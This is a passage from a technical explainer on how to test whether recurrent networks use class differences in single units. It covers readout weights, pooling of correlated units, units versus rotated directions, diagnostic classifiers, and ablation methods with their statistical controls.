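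The product is also more meaningful than the mean difference alone, because the scale of a unit's activation can be arbitrary. Phuong and Lampert's *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* studies feedforward networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten doesn't change the network's function. A gap of 0.04 with a readout weight of 5 becomes a gap of 0.40 with a weight of 0.5, and the contribution stays at 0.20. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) describes a way to transform the weights in a class of recurrent networks that also preserves the whole mapping from inputs to outputs over time. Tanh units don't allow this rescaling, since doubling the input to tanh doesn't double its output.

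In a network with one hidden layer and a single output at the end, the product of a unit's activation gap and its readout weight gives the full effect of its final activation on the score gap. At earlier steps, the unit can also affect other units through the recurrent weights. Suppose the unit with the gap of 0.60 has a recurrent weight of 0.5 into a second unit whose activation is near zero. One step later, the second unit's activation differs between the classes by about 0.30. If the second unit's readout weight is 3, the score gap changes by about 0.9, which is 150 times the first unit's direct contribution.

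Hupkes and colleagues found a unit that may work this way. They trained a GRU with 15 hidden units to read expressions such as "(ten minus (five plus three))" one word at a time and give the result. Two of the units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but only one of them had a sizeable readout weight. The network needs the instruction to subtract only to process the next number, so the other unit could affect the answer entirely through recurrent weights, though Hupkes and colleagues did not test this.

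Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, give a procedure for finding the units that can affect the output. It starts with the units that have a non-zero readout weight, adds every unit with a non-zero recurrent weight into a unit already on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. Removing the remaining units doesn't change the network's outputs. However, trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so nearly every unit would join the list straight away. A small readout weight therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use a unit.

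### Pooling many weak units

A large readout weight amplifies a unit's variation as well as its class difference. The small-gap unit has a standard deviation of 0.10 within each class. With a weight of 5, its contribution has a within-class standard deviation of 0.5 and a class difference of 0.20, so its $d$ is still 0.4. The network has to combine it with other units to separate the classes reliably.

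Suppose $N$ units each have a mean difference $\Delta$ in the same direction and a standard deviation $s$ within each class, and every pair has a correlation $r$ within each class. The sum of their activations has a mean difference of $N\Delta$. Its variance includes $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, so the standardised difference of the sum is

$$d_N = \frac{N\Delta}{\sqrt{N s^2 + N(N-1)\, r s^2}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}}$$

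*Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* (Andrei, Pojoga and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for neurons in monkey visual cortex, with the mean number of spikes in place of $\Delta$. If the sum is normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a threshold halfway between its class means correctly classifies a fraction $\Phi(d_N/2)$ of the sequences. The table gives this accuracy, in per cent, for units with $d = 0.4$.

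| Units | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 10 | 74 | 73 | 68 |
| 100 | 98 | 92 | 73 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 | 97 | 74 |

A hundred independent units, each only slightly better than guessing, are almost always right when combined. Even weak correlation removes much of this gain, because $d_N$ cannot exceed $d/\sqrt{r}$. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of units does better than ten independent ones. Simulations in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, a study of visual cortex, also reached a plateau, at a few hundred neurons. The level of the plateau depends on the structure of the correlations and on how well the readout accounts for them.

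The formula assumes that the units are equally selective, equally variable and equally correlated, and that the readout weights them equally. The correlation must also be calculated from sequences of the same class. If both classes were pooled, two independent units with a $d$ of 0.4 would show a correlation of about 0.04 from the class difference alone.

Much of the shared variation in the brain appears when an animal sees the same stimulus repeatedly, whereas in a trained network it usually comes from differences between sequences. For example, a lukewarm positive review might move every sentiment unit part of the way towards its negative value. Adding more units of the same kind can't correct this, because the shared variation looks exactly like a change in sentiment. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes such variation as a potentially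 fundamental limit on the information in a pool of neurons. In a model of hearing, *Auditory Frequency and Intensity Discrimination Explained Using a Cortical Population Rate Code* found that the pool's $d'$ was about 70 per cent larger without correlation than with a correlation of 0.25.

Other shared variation is easier to remove. Suppose 50 units have higher activations for class A and 50 for class B, and all 100 also rise slightly with the length of the review. A readout that subtracts the second group from the first combines their class differences and cancels the effect of length. With a correlation of 0.1 between all pairs, accuracy is again 98 per cent rather than 73. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* finds that positive correlations in a two-pool arrangement can even reduce errors by orders of magnitude.

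For any set of units, the best possible linear readout reaches

$$d_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\boldsymbol{\Delta}^{\top} C^{-1} \boldsymbol{\Delta}}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ lists the units' mean differences and $C$ is the table of their variances and covariances within a class. This means that even a unit with no class difference can be useful. Suppose one unit has a $d$ of 0.4 and responds to both sentiment and length, while another responds only to length, has a $d$ of 0 and has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second unit (if both have the same spread) removes most of the variation due to length and raises $d$ from 0.4 to 0.92. Accuracy rises from 58 to 68 per cent, although a ranking by class means would put the second unit last.

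### Units or directions

In a layer with 650 units, like those in the English model of Lakretz and colleagues, each class mean is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Suppose the two means are a distance of 1 apart and differ by the same amount in every unit. Each unit then shows a mean difference of $1/\sqrt{650} \approx 0.039$. If the standard deviation is 0.10 in every direction, a single unit has a $d$ of about 0.4, but the classes are ten standard deviations apart along the line between their means. The sentiment neuron is close to the opposite extreme, since it separates the classes almost as well alone as all 4,096 units do together.

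As with the best single unit, the researcher has to measure $d$ along the best direction on sequences that weren't used to find it. With 200 sequences per class and 650 independent units that don't distinguish the classes, the two estimated means would still be about 0.25 apart by chance. The direction between them would sort about 90 per cent of those same sequences correctly, but it would do no better than guessing on new ones.

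If a class can lie along any direction, single units may be the wrong thing to average. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) presents the argument from rotation. In a linear network that computes $W_2 W_1 x$, one can rotate the hidden activations with a matrix $O$ and have the next layer undo the rotation:

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\,x$$

The output is the same, but every hidden unit is now a mixture of the old ones. Suppose one unit has a mean difference of 0.60 between positive and negative reviews and another has none. After a 45-degree rotation, both have a mean difference with a magnitude of 0.42. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either version, so the selectivity of its single units is arbitrary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a rotation can make units respond to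 several features even when the features' directions remain at right angles.

Recurrent networks are usually nonlinear, though, and tanh acts on each unit separately. If the inputs to two tanh units are 2 and 0, the activations are 0.96 and 0. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives 0.68 for both, whereas rotating the inputs first gives 0.89 for both. The next layer therefore can't simply undo a rotation applied before the tanh.

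Albertini and Sontag prove a general version of this in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, for simple recurrent networks with activation functions such as tanh. If two such networks give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, they have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be reordered and some may have reversed signs. By contrast, a linear recurrent network can be rewritten in any set of axes without changing its outputs. The theorem holds for all but exceptional choices of weights and doesn't cover gated networks. It also applies only to networks that behave identically, so it doesn't imply that two training runs will produce matching units.

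The gates in an LSTM also favour the unit axes, as Radford and colleagues suggested for the sentiment neuron. If the network stored two pieces of information as 45-degree mixtures, erasing only one of them would require combining entries of the cell state, which a forget gate can't do. This preference for the axes is weaker in some networks, because tanh is almost linear near zero and a forget gate with the same value for all units scales all directions equally.

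Special axes still don't have to line up with the classes a researcher cares about. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses "privileged basis" for axes that the network's design singles out, and argues that such axes encourage features to align with single units but don't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested what causes this alignment by changing the activation function to favour directions other than the unit axes. The activations then clustered around the new directions, which suggests that the activation function produces the alignment, rather than the unit itself.

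Most direct comparisons between units and rotated axes come from feedforward image networks. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted the visual concepts that matched single units among 256 units in AlexNet, before and after random rotations. The later version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that rotation significantly reduced this count in both networks tested, which suggests that units are more meaningful than other directions. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared copies of a 20-layer image network trained from different random seeds. Their units matched better than randomly rotated axes did, so separate training runs tend to produce similar units.

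*Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) also provides some evidence from a recurrent network, which learned to track an animal's head direction from how fast the head turns. The network's active units formed separate groups. Some responded to direction but little to turning speed, while others responded to direction and to either clockwise or anticlockwise turns. An arbitrary rotation would have blended these groups. Yet the units in each group preferred different directions that together covered the full circle, so the code was also distributed.

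*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) is more favourable to directions. The researchers chose 80 units in ResNet50, a feedforward image network, and collected the 300 images that most activated each one. They used a method called CRAFT to break down the layer's activations on those images into a small set of directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. In three experiments, participants saw nine images that strongly activated either a unit or its matching direction, then picked which of two other images belonged with them. They did better with directions, especially in deeper layers.

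The researchers describe this test as only a loose proxy for interpretability, since people can group similar images without understanding what they share. In all but one part of the network, zeroing the activation along a direction also lowered the network's class score more than zeroing a unit did. But a direction can include many units, so this difference may partly reflect how much activation each intervention removed. The method requires non-negative activations, so it can't be applied directly to tanh hidden states.

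There is good reason to examine single units in recurrent networks, but also to examine directions that combine many units. Comparing unit averages identifies most of the class information that a linear readout can use if the best unit separates new sequences nearly as well as the best direction, but misses most of it if the direction does much better.

### What a diagnostic classifier adds

A diagnostic classifier looks for such a direction automatically. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a separate, simple model to predict some property from the whole hidden state. If a hundred independent units each had a $d$ of 0.4, a researcher comparing unit averages would find no unit with an accuracy above about 58 per cent, but a well-trained linear classifier using all of them could approach 98 per cent.

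Hupkes and colleagues, who introduced the term "diagnostic classifier", used these classifiers to find out how their GRU does arithmetic. The network could use a recursive strategy, working out each bracket separately and storing the intermediate results, or a cumulative strategy, keeping a running total and remembering whether to add or subtract. After "three" in "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", it should hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket, if it uses the recursive strategy, and 6 if it uses the cumulative one.

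The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict each strategy's values at every step. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals but only 0.52 with the recursive values. On expressions of that length, a classifier could also tell with 93 per cent accuracy whether the network should be adding or subtracting. Averages for two classes could not have compared the strategies, because the strategies predict a different number at each word. However, the success with running totals is less surprising because the network's output layer already computes the final total from the hidden state with a linear formula. The fit was also poor for expressions that nest to the right.

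Diagnostic classifiers need more careful controls than averages do. With 1,300 units and only 400 sequences, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training sequences perfectly, even with random labels, so only accuracy on new sequences is informative. The controls with shuffled labels and untrained networks apply here too. The classifier's weights also don't reliably identify which units encode the class. In the example with sentiment and length, the unit that responds only to length would get a large negative weight even though its average activation doesn't differ between classes.

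A more complex classifier finds more information, but the network may not be able to use it. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two rarely active features share one dimension. A simple nonlinear decoder can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear classifier could therefore miss information that a network's nonlinear gates might use. Hupkes and colleagues warn that, conversely, a complex classifier may compute a property that the network never computes.

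Even a linear classifier can read information from a network's hidden state that the network doesn't use for its current task. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (Lei, Ito and Bashivan, 2024) reports this in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. The networks saw a series of objects and had to report whether the current one matched an earlier one in location, category or identity. In networks trained on all three properties, classifiers could read a property from the hidden state with over 85 per cent accuracy even when it mattered only for other tasks. Networks trained on a single property preserved the others much less well.

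The same experiments show why the time step also matters for unit averages. Classifiers trained on activations from the step when an object appeared worked poorly at later steps, although new classifiers trained on those later steps could still recover the information. Lei and colleagues found that a rotation captured most of the change from one step to the next. A unit with a clear class difference at one step could therefore have almost none at the next, even though the network still holds the information.

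Whether information along a direction affects the output depends partly on the angle between that direction and the readout weights. In a layer of 650 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the readout direction, positive or negative, so only about 4% of a class difference along it would reach the output directly. The recurrent weights could still turn the difference towards the readout at a later step, but we can't tell from the classifier's accuracy whether they do.

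Brains don't use all the available information either. Andrei and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the visual cortex while monkeys tried to detect faint striped patterns. Detection of the faintest pattern improved by 9.9 per cent when the activated neurons preferred stripes at an angle similar to the pattern's. It did not improve when the angles differed by more than 45 degrees, although the best strategy would have been to pool both groups.

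Shi and colleagues rank a successful classifier near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features. Stronger claims require a researcher to change the feature inside the network and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

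## What removing or altering units shows about their use

To test whether a network uses a class difference in a unit's activation, a researcher can change that activation while the network is running and measure the effect on the output. This is more direct evidence than a successful classifier or a small readout weight, neither of which settles the question. In a recurrent network, the researcher must choose which vector to change, at which time steps, and to what value, and a poor choice can hide a real effect or create a false one.

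### Which vector, and at which steps

In an LSTM, changing the hidden state and changing the cell state test different things. If a unit's cell holds 1.5 for class A, setting the unit's entry in $h_t$ to zero for one step hides that value from the rest of the network at that step, but the cell still holds it and can pass it on at the next step. Setting the entry in $c_t$ to zero erases the value unless later input supplies it again. A simple recurrent network or a GRU has only $h_t$, so setting the unit's entry to zero both hides and erases the value.

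The researcher can also measure a unit's direct contribution by changing only the copy of its activation that goes to the output layer, leaving the recurrent computation unchanged. For the unit with a readout weight of 0.01, this would measure the direct contribution of 0.006 but not the roughly 0.9 that it contributed through a second unit.

The number of steps for which a unit is changed matters because the network has memory. In the earlier one-unit network, whose activation fades gradually, setting the second value to zero makes all the later ones zero too. A unit that responds only to the current word would be back to normal one step later. A network with a line attractor can also undo much of a brief change, because its hidden state drifts back towards the line, but holding the unit at the new value would keep pushing the state away. Researchers should therefore choose the steps to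 suit the claim they are testing. To test whether a unit stores whether the subject is singular or plural until the verb arrives, they should change it between the subject and the verb.

### Zero, the mean or the value for the other class

The three usual replacements for a unit's activation are zero, the unit's mean and its value on a matched input from the other class. The table shows their average effects for the unit with the small gap, whose class means are 0.52 and 0.48, assuming a readout weight of 5. A higher score gap favours class A.

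| Replacement | Change in score gap, class A sequences | Change in score gap, class B sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.60 | −2.40 |
| Mean of both classes (0.50) | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Value on a matched input of the other class | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Setting the unit to zero puts it about five standard deviations below its usual activation and pushes the output strongly towards B for both classes. The network would then misclassify many class A sequences. Nearly all of these errors would come from losing the unit's baseline of about 0.50, which the output layer's constant normally offsets, but they would make the unit look like a class A detector.

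Zero is sometimes a natural value for a unit. The number units that Lakretz and colleagues describe store grammatical number as a negative value, so zero may be close to their normal state when they store nothing.

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean removes the difference between classes but keeps the unit's baseline. It also removes any other information the unit carries about a particular sequence, such as the sequence's length. The mean can be a value the unit never takes, such as 0 for a unit that switches between −1 and 1.

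For a matched replacement, the researcher runs two sentences, such as "the boys near the car" and "the boy near the car", and copies the unit's value at each step from the second run into the first. A unit that doesn't distinguish the two sentences keeps its original value, so any change in the output must come from the difference between the sentences. The method therefore suits claims about a class difference. It requires sentence pairs of equal length that differ in little besides class, which are easy to build for grammatical number but hard to find for film reviews. The combination of activations can still be unusual, since one unit has its singular value while all the others have their plural values.

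Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared the three replacements in Qwen2.5-32B. This is a transformer, a type of language model without a recurrent hidden state. They first scored every unit in its feed-forward layers:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

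Here $z_i$ is the unit's activation on each of two matched inputs, and $L$ measures how strongly the model favors the correct answer for the original input. The score resembles the product of mean difference and readout weight, but the derivative accounts for every path from the unit to the answer. The score is accurate only for small changes in activation.

Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the top 0.1 per cent of units for one task while the model did a different task. The tasks came from four domains. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

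| Domain of the units | Matched input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

With every method, the units mattered more for their own domain. Within that domain, matched replacement did two to eight times as much damage as the other methods. Han and colleagues explain that matched replacement pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas the other methods mostly remove information. They also chose the units using an attribution score that estimates the effect of matched replacement, which favoured that method.

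Replacing these units' activations with zero did about as much damage as replacing them with the mean, perhaps because zero was not far from their usual activations. A researcher can't assume the same for a tanh unit with a baseline of 0.50.

### Comparing the damage with other classes and other units

A fall in accuracy on class A is weak evidence by itself. In a network with two classes, anything that pushes all the scores towards B lowers accuracy on A and raises it on B, even if the network separates the classes as well as before. The AUC of the score gap detects a loss of separation and is unaffected by a shift that is the same for every sequence. With more than two classes, the researcher should report the damage to each class.

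Removing a unit doesn't always hurt classification of the class with the highest mean activation, as Martin's removals showed. The readout weights are one possible reason. Suppose a unit averages 0.9 for class A and 0.8 for class B, with a readout weight of 0.1 into A's score and 2 into B's. Setting the unit to zero lowers A's score by an average of 0.09 on class A sequences and B's score by an average of 1.6 on class B sequences.

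The researcher also needs to know how much damage removing an equal number of random units would do. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* describes a 125-million-parameter transformer in which some feed-forward units compute logical combinations such as "A and not B". Removing all of these units raised the prediction error by 3.20 nats (units of error based on natural logarithms) early in training and by 5.16 nats at the end. Removing the same number of random ordinary units raised it by 1.11 nats early on and by 4.63 at the end, so most of the increase had nothing to do with logic. Without this comparison, the model would seem to have become much more dependent on logic.

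The random units used for comparison should also match the selective ones in activity. Hayne and colleagues divided the units in each layer of four feedforward image networks into 16 equal groups by overall activity and by selectivity, the difference between a unit's mean activation for one class and for the others. They then set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. In all four networks, the correct class fell furthest when they removed the group that was both most selective and most active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. Removing selective units that weren't highly active had much less effect.

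Setting units to zero may explain part of this pattern. With the same weight, zeroing an activation of 0.9 changes the input to the next layer nine times as much as zeroing one of 0.1. Hayne and colleagues also found that removing units with a strong preference for other classes had no effect on the class they were testing. Those units may already have been near zero for that class, so zeroing them would have changed little. Setting them to the values they take for another class would have been a stronger test.

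A matched control can follow the same steps as a permutation test. For each selective unit, the researcher picks a random unit with a similar average activation size, then removes all the randomly picked units together and records the damage. After repeating this for 999 random sets, the researcher calculates the p-value as the share of all 1,000 sets, including the selective one, whose removal did at least as much damage as removing the selective set.

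Randomly chosen units are a less suitable control when the replacement values come from the other class, because these units may hardly differ between classes and so would barely change. The researcher can instead replace the selective units' values with those from a different sequence of the same class, for example by copying from "the girls near the car" into "the boys near the car". If this does as much damage as copying from "the boy near the car", the class difference isn't the cause of the damage.

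### Silencing groups of units in models of taste cortex

In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used units' average responses to choose which ones to silence, which makes their experiment one of the most relevant to class averages. Thirteen mice tasted mixtures of sugar and salt, waited about three seconds, and licked left or right depending on which ingredient dominated. The researchers recorded neurons in the part of the cortex that processes taste. For each of the 23 recording sessions, they trained a recurrent network to make the same choices. The networks had 160 units on average, and about 17 per cent of each network's units also had to reproduce the average activity of the recorded neurons.

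The researchers averaged each unit's activity in 200-millisecond windows for each of the eight mixtures. They called a unit linear if its average rose or fell steadily with the proportion of sugar, and a step unit if its average jumped near the midpoint. They used trials with wrong choices to distinguish two kinds of step unit. Step-perception units followed the dominant taste even when the network chose the wrong side, while step-choice units followed the chosen side. A unit got a label if it showed the pattern in any window.

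They then held all units of one type at zero for the whole trial. To measure the effect on activity, they found the direction in which the population varied most with the mixture, and did the same for the choice. In the table, 1 means that silencing left the direction unchanged, and 0 means that the new direction was unrelated to the old one.

| Units silenced | Share of all units | Mixture direction | Choice direction | Accuracy |
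|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24% | 0.21 | 0.02 | Fell |
| Step-perception | 27% | 0.24 | 0.17 | Fell |
| Step-choice | 26% | 0.56 | 0.02 | Fell |
| All units without a label | 57% | 0.95 | 0.96 | No significant change |

Silencing more than half the units had no detectable effect on the choices, while silencing a quarter of the units could seriously impair them. Accuracy also fell for each type when Lang and colleagues silenced only labelled units that had been fitted to recorded neurons, about six to eight units per network.

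Of the 2,092 unlabelled units, 197 had significantly different activity for mostly sugary and mostly salty mixtures just after tasting. At the significance threshold of 0.01, chance would explain only about 20 of them. Silencing all the unlabelled units together did no detectable harm, so a real difference between class means doesn't guarantee that a recurrent network depends on the unit.

The effect of silencing units also depended on when it was done. Silencing linear units during the first 1.2 seconds after tasting lowered accuracy, but silencing them during the last 1.2 seconds before the choice did not. Silencing either kind of step unit lowered accuracy only in the later period. Silencing linear units late in the trial weakened the activity related to choice without significantly lowering accuracy, so a visible change in a network's activity doesn't always affect its decisions.

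The table doesn't cleanly separate the effects of each type, because a unit could have different labels at different times. The 1,589 labelled units had 2,815 labels between them, so silencing the linear units also silenced many step units. About 77 per cent of labelled units responded to taste, compared with 29 per cent of unlabelled ones, so silencing a labelled unit probably removed more activity on average. Silencing random units matched for activity would show how much of the damage came from this difference. The experiment also set units to zero in groups, so it can't show whether any single unit was essential.

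### Networks trained to keep two signals apart

Tomoda and Yamaguti (2026), in *Mutual information minimization enhances noise robustness and induces fault containment*, trained GRUs in which they encouraged a division of labour. Each network had 100 hidden units and received the sum of two chaotic signals, known as the Lorenz and Rössler systems. It had to reconstruct both signals, and each output could read from all 100 units. The researchers divided the units into two fixed groups of 50 and added a penalty to the training loss:

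$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_I\, \hat I(g_1; g_2) + \lambda_{\text{reg}} L_{\text{reg}}$$

The term $\hat I(g_1; g_2)$ estimates the mutual information between the groups, which is how much the activity of one reveals about the activity of the other. The last term keeps the weights small. Control networks had only the first and last terms. One group came to follow the Lorenz signal and the other the Rössler signal, although the penalty didn't specify which group should handle which signal.

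For each output, the primary group is the one whose activity correlated more strongly with that output. The researchers zeroed up to 20 randomly chosen units from one group throughout the sequence and measured $R^2$, the share of the signal's variation that the output reproduced. The table shows how much lower $R^2$ was after removing 20 primary units than after removing 20 from the other group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

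| Output | With the penalty | Control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.878 (0.774 to 0.982) | 0.043 (−0.024 to 0.109) |
| Rössler | 0.211 (0.085 to 0.337) | 0.014 (−0.006 to 0.033) |

Testing both groups on both outputs helps to rule out the possibility that removing one group does more damage only because its units are more active. If that were the case, removing that group should harm both outputs, but in the penalised networks each output depended mainly on its own group.

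The control networks provide weaker evidence for a distributed code than they seem to. Their two groups were arbitrary halves, so even if some units handled only one signal, both halves would probably contain such units, and removing 20 random units from either half would do similar damage. However, the correlations that Tomoda and Yamaguti plotted for a control network showed units in both halves responding similarly to both signals, which does suggest that the signals share units.

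The penalty also made the task harder to learn. Only 21 of 107 penalised networks were accurate enough for the ablation tests, compared with 36 of 50 controls. The experiment shows that a recurrent network can keep two functions in separate units, but only when trained with a penalty that ordinary training doesn't include.

### When no single removal matters

A network can depend on a feature even if it can do without any single unit that carries it. This redundancy can arise when many units each supply a small share of the signal, as in the earlier example of 100 units that each contributed 0.02 to the score gap. On a class A sequence, setting one of these units to its class B value lowers the probability of class A only from 73.1 to 72.7 per cent, but setting all 100 to their class B values changes the network's answer to class B.

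Units can also act as backups for each other. If two units each add 3 to the score gap for class A and the rest of the network adds −1, the total is 5. Removing either unit leaves 2, so the network still chooses class A. Removing both leaves −1 and changes the answer. Someone who tested only single units would conclude that neither affects the decision. When units each contribute a share of the score, the small changes from removing them one at a time roughly add up to the joint effect, but with backups the joint effect on accuracy can be far greater than the sum of the single effects. Removing units in pairs or larger groups can reveal backups, though a network of 1,300 units has about 845,000 pairs.

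Removing a direction is a way to test many units at once. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $m$ is a reference state, such as the midpoint between the class means, the researcher replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - \big((h - m)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

This sets the state's position along $v$ to that of the reference state and leaves all other directions unchanged. In the earlier layer of 650 units, the class means were a distance of 1 apart, with the same difference of 0.039 in every unit. Removing the direction between the means would shift each unit by about 0.02 on average, a fifth of its standard deviation, but would erase the class difference in all 650 units. In a recurrent network, the researcher usually has to repeat the removal at every step, because later input and the recurrent weights can rebuild the difference.

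The two tests gave very different results for the function-word unit in the transformer of *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*. Removing the unit alone had a negligible effect of less than 0.001 nats, equivalent to changing the probability of the correct next word by about a tenth of one per cent. Removing its direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, and it hurt predictions most at function words. For a unit that tracks sentence boundaries, removing the direction did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one.

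These ratios don't show the absolute size of the damage. A random direction in a layer with 768 output dimensions may carry little of the layer's activity, so removing it may do almost nothing. A stricter control would use directions along which the activations vary as much as along the feature's direction. The result also comes from a network without recurrence, but the arithmetic of shares and backups applies to a hidden state too.

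### What each result allows a researcher to conclude

If removing a unit has no effect, the network doesn't need that unit on the tested sequences while all the others are working. This doesn't show that the network doesn't use the class difference, because other units may carry it too. It also doesn't rule out a small contribution from the unit. If none of 200 decisions changes, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

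Accuracy is insensitive to small effects. Suppose the score gaps for class A sequences average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the network chooses A whenever the gap is above zero. About five of 200 sequences would be wrong. With a readout weight of 5, setting the unit with the small gap to its class B value would lower the average score gap by 0.20 but add only two or three errors. The change in score is much easier to detect, because each sequence can be compared with itself, with and without the replacement. If the unit's values on matched sequences have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the average change over 200 pairs is about 0.025, or an eighth of the effect.

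When removing a unit does cause damage, the conclusion depends on the replacement value. Damage from setting a unit to zero shows that the network needs the unit's activation to be roughly normal, but not that it uses the difference between classes. Zero may create a hidden state that never occurs in normal use, and the network may fail because of that state rather than the missing information. Replacing the activation with its value from a sentence of the other class avoids zero but may have no effect even when the network uses the unit. Removing unit 1150, which controls the number units in the English model, along with similar units harmed agreement. If its activation is the same for singular and plural subjects, however, replacing it with its value from a sentence of the other number would change nothing.

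The evidence that a network uses a unit's class difference is much stronger if replacing the unit's value in a class A sequence with a matched value from class B moves the output towards class B, but replacing it with a value from another class A sequence does not. It is also useful to test the reverse, since copying the unit's class A value into a class B sequence should move the output towards class A. Even then, the unit may only pass on information that other units also hold.

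Altering a single unit with a $d$ of 0.4 will rarely change many decisions, whether the unit is one of a hundred useful contributors or has no influence on the output. To tell which, the researcher can rank the units by $d$ on one half of the sequences. On the other half, the researcher can replace the activations of the top 10, 50 and 100 units with their values from matched sequences of the other class and, as a control, from other sequences of the same class. If the change in score keeps growing as the group expands to include weaker units, and the same-class replacements have little effect, the network is using the small differences.
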